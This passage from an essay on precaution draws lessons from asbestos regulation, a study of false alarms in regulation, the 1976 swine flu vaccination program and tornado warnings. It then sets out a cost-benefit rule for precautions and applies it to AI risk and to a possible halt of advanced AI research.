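The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) consists mostly of cases in which governments did too little after an early warning. Asbestos is one of the clearest. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported its "evil effects" after a microscope showed that the dust was made of sharp, jagged particles (Owen and McAloon, *A Practical Guide to Asbestos Claims*, 2020). In 1906 French inspectors reported that 16 people had died in the first five years of an asbestos textile factory (*Hazards of unsettling the dust*, Times Higher Education, 2001).

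The disease had no name until after Nellie Kershaw died in 1924. She was 33 and had spent seven years spinning asbestos into yarn. Newman Taylor's *The Asbestos Story* describes how the pathologist William Cooke found asbestos fibers in her scarred lungs and called the cause of death asbestosis. Britain introduced its first asbestos regulations in 1931, which was 33 years after Deane's warning, and IBAS's *Oral Histories of the Asbestos Tragedy in Scotland* notes that they covered only workers in certain processes. *Too Little, Too Late*, a study of how the government made the regulations, reports that historians broadly agree they came long after people understood the hazard.

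*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in Late Lessons, begins with Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease had been "badly missed". It then describes a hospital surgeon who died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under his hospital. His family received £1.15 million in compensation in 2000, only a year after Britain banned the last commonly used type of asbestos.

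In 1898, Deane had enough evidence to justify keeping asbestos dust out of workers' lungs, but not to claim that asbestos caused cancer, because the evidence for that came decades later. If the government had required every asbestos factory to keep dust out of workers' lungs, it would have protected many people from diseases that nobody had yet identified. Waiting was especially harmful because the diseases take decades to appear, so by the time the evidence was conclusive, many future patients had already inhaled the fibers.

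Like asbestos, AI could do irreversible harm, and it could do so faster. Asbestos inspectors soon had deaths to count, but people who warn about extinction will never have that kind of evidence. They have to rely on indirect signs, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### How many warnings are false alarms?

Asbestos became a famous case because the warning was right. A fair argument about delay also has to count the warnings that were wrong. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless activity, and found 88. They accepted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not real. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false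 alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 Late Lessons volume, list all 88 with their classifications, which add up as follows:

| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody had regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

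The four genuine false alarms were swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn disease that American officials expected to return in force in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions.

Critics had chosen the 88 cases as examples of overregulation, not as a random sample of warnings, so the 4 false alarms among them do not show that only about 5% of warnings are wrong. Of the 32 cases listed as clearly real or clearly unfounded risks, 4 were false alarms (12.5%). If every case with uncertain evidence also proved to be a false alarm, the total would be 36 out of 88 (41%).

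Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and his colleagues had used questionable criteria to call uncertain risks real, for example by treating statistical associations between a substance and a disease as if they were known to be causal. The list partly supports this complaint, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavoring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

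Their definition also leaves out some of the most damaging false warnings. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no such link, but vaccination in Britain fell. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case counts as an alarm without regulation. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of overregulation, but an assessment of the harm false warnings do has to include it.

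The swine flu episode shows how a sincere warning can go wrong. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and another pandemic was due according to several theories. President Ford asked leading experts for advice. They voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, although some later said the decision had seemed already made. One member of an advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

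The government suspended the program in December after reports of a rare nerve disease among the about 40 million people vaccinated. By then officials knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what people knew and how many a pandemic might have killed. Their first lesson from the case is that advisers should not suggest there is a consensus when there is none.

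False alarms may damage later warnings less than people assume. *False alarms and close calls* reports that about three quarters of American tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms, and it questions the usual belief that such errors stop people from responding. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on warnings, advises forecasters to include the uncertainty in every warning and to explain false alarms afterwards. But real tornadoes regularly remind people why tornado warnings exist, whereas someone who predicts extinction and gets the date wrong has no earlier success of the same kind to point to.

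### Precaution without a consensus

B is only the difference that a correction makes, and one more rebuttal will hardly change the chance of catastrophe, so the danger of extinction doesn't make it worthwhile to correct every skeptic, however uncertain the case. C can also include part of the harm from that catastrophe. Suppose a campaigner announces that a skeptic is wrong to say superintelligence will not arrive before 2030, and the skeptic turns out to be right. The danger might still come in 2035, when fewer people would listen to the campaigner. Irreversible harm makes correcting too early and correcting too late both more harmful, so it isn't by itself a reason to speak with more certainty.

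It does strengthen the case for precautions, which follow a different rule. Let q be the probability that a danger is real, K the cost of a precaution, and D the harm that the precaution would prevent if the danger is real. The precaution is worthwhile when

q > K ÷ D

If a measure costs one unit and would prevent 50 units of harm, it is worth taking when the danger has more than a 2% chance of being real. Announcing that the danger is real, and that anyone who doubts it is mistaken, might require a probability of 80% or 95%. When the probability falls between those figures, a government should act without anyone claiming to be certain. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this principle to the environment, stating that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective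 measures.

In March 2020, WHO could have advised people to open windows and avoid crowded rooms in case the virus was airborne, and asked the public to leave the scarce respirators for hospitals. It could have done both without first deciding how the virus spread.

The rule works only if D is the harm a particular measure would prevent and K includes any new dangers the measure creates. Otherwise people could justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meats such as bacon, can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning, so a ban could have killed people. American regulators still allowed nitrites but lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the harmful reaction.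 Within a year, almost all bacon had no detectable amount of these carcinogens.

Under this rule, the size of the risk from AI matters less in deciding on audits than in deciding on a worldwide halt to advanced research, because a halt would delay medical and other benefits and might move the work to less careful developers. The 10% median in AI Impacts' survey is not enough to decide whether to call a halt, because it does not measure how much a halt would reduce the risk.

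Hansen and Tickner also recommend reviewing precautions as evidence arrives, which reduces the harm from a mistaken one. A government can end a halt if the danger proves smaller than it feared, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its developer has released it for anyone to download.
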